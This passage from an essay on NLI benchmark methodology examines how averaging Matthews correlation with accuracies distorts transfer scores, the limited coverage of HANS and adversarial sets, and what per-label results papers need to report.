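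### What the transfer average hides

Liu and colleagues summarise transfer in one number. For BERT base it is

(75.4 + 36.2 + 54.2 + 66.1) / 4 = 58.0.

The average covers four test sets, and the score on one of them, the GLUE diagnostic set, is a Matthews correlation instead of an accuracy. Always giving the most frequent label would score 52.7 on RTE, 0 on the diagnostic set, 56.7 on SICK and 60.4 on SciTail, an average of 42.5. BERT base averages 15.5 points above this baseline, and 9 of those points come from the diagnostic set alone. SICK reduces the margin because BERT scores below the baseline there.

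The correlation also changes faster than accuracy. If a test has three equally common labels and a model predicts each equally often, the correlation is 1.5 times the accuracy minus 0.5. A one-point gain in accuracy then raises the correlation by 1.5 points, so the diagnostic set gets extra weight in the average, although it has fewer items than SICK or SciTail.

Averaging a correlation with accuracies can change the direction of a result. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa large on four NLI datasets and compared it with an ensemble of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. The ensemble's transfer average was lower, 66.6 against 67.2, only because its correlation was lower, 47.4 against 50.2. Its average over the three accuracies was slightly higher, 73.0 against 72.9.

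The same could be true of the study's 1.4-point loss on transfer after using a product of experts to debias against word overlap. If accuracy on RTE, SICK and SciTail stayed the same, the diagnostic correlation would have to fall from 36.2 to 30.6 to produce this loss. That drop is equivalent to roughly four points of accuracy on the 1,100 diagnostic pairs, and it would be a different finding from a small loss on all four sets.

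### How much of the task the tests cover

Both suites may cover too little of the task to show that a model infers robustly, even if it relies less on a shortcut and does better on independent data. HANS has thirty templates, and the transfer sets add simple captions, school science, news and a small hand-built set.

Rajaee and colleagues found a weakness that HANS can't detect. They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, sorted by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

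| Overlap | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The error that HANS targets largely disappears when even one word differs. The model also rejects many true entailments because few words match. In one pair, the premise describes several young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis describes "youthful human beings" playing a card game around a flat surface. The three debiasing methods that Rajaee and colleagues tried, including the product of experts, didn't correct this reverse bias. A model can therefore improve on HANS and remain just as unreliable on ordinary paraphrases.

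In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) call a benchmark valid if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task. At a minimum, they say, the test data must cover the full range of language in the chosen domain, test all the behaviours the task calls for, and be free enough of artefacts that a system can't come close to human scores without those behaviours. They also ask for reliable labels, enough items to detect differences that matter, and an incentive against harmful social biases.

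Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. It can exclude skills the target model already has, even if they are essential to the task. It can also reward a new model for making different errors rather than fewer, since the test contains only the old model's errors. For example, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on the ANLI rounds that workers wrote against RoBERTa.

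This criticism applies more to ANLI and the hard splits than to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues chose their constructions by grammar, not by searching for BERT's errors. Bowman and Dahl accept that expert-written sets can help diagnose specific failures, but they object to using them to measure overall progress, because experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study. The same objection applies to an average over several adversarial sets.

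Under their definition, a clear improvement on a fully valid benchmark should carry over to any other valid test of the same task in the same domain. So if a model gains on HANS and loses on RTE, at least one of the two is not a valid test of NLI as a whole, unless they count as different domains. HANS was never meant to test NLI as a whole, so the scores can disagree without contradiction, but neither can stand in for performance on the whole task.

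Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) go further and argue that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding", because a benchmark can't distinguish a model that uses cues from one that draws inferences if both get the same score. This is true of a single total score, but scores on well-designed subsets can refute particular explanations. For example, GPT-4's scores on both labels of the HANS lexical overlap items rule out the overlap rule as an explanation of its answers on those items, though many other shortcuts remain untested.

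No finite set of tests could cover every kind of inference, so requiring full coverage would rule out any claim of improvement. A claim limited to the constructions, text types and labels that researchers tested is still worth making, but calling a model "more robust" without stating those limits goes beyond the evidence.

### What a table would need to report

The requirements differ for each step of the argument:

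| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The model does better where the shortcut fails | Accuracy on those items alone, by template, over several seeds and without tuning on the test |
| It relies less on the shortcut | Accuracy for each label, AUC, and how its answers change when an edit removes the cue but keeps the correct label |
| It does no worse on independent data | Each set separately, with accuracy for each label, the majority baseline, the label mapping and the score of a shortcut-only model trained on the same data as the main model |
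| It infers more robustly | Results on kinds of inference that the method didn't target, such as entailments with little overlap, and on newly written items |

Most of this work requires no further training. Researchers can calculate accuracy by label and AUC from outputs they already have, and releasing those outputs would let others do the same. Counterfactual edits and new test items take more effort, but language models can now write both, as long as someone checks the labels.

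Reporting accuracy for each label, the simplest of these additions, can expose a failed training run. One study reported 47.3% accuracy on RTE for a model trained on sentences without nouns. That is 131 of 277 pairs, exactly the number that carry one of the two labels, so the model had probably given the same answer every time. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later repeated the experiment with three seeds, the models averaged 62.9%. Accuracy for each label would have shown the failure as 100% on one label and 0% on the other.

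Supporting the claim about robust inference also requires larger tests as models improve. Bowman and Dahl point out that raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors as raising it from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many items. All eight large language models already score above 90% on the 148 cue-free pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected. Each answer changes a model's score by 0.7 points, which is too coarse to rank the best models. Label quality also limits such comparisons. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 finding that about a fifth of the examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.
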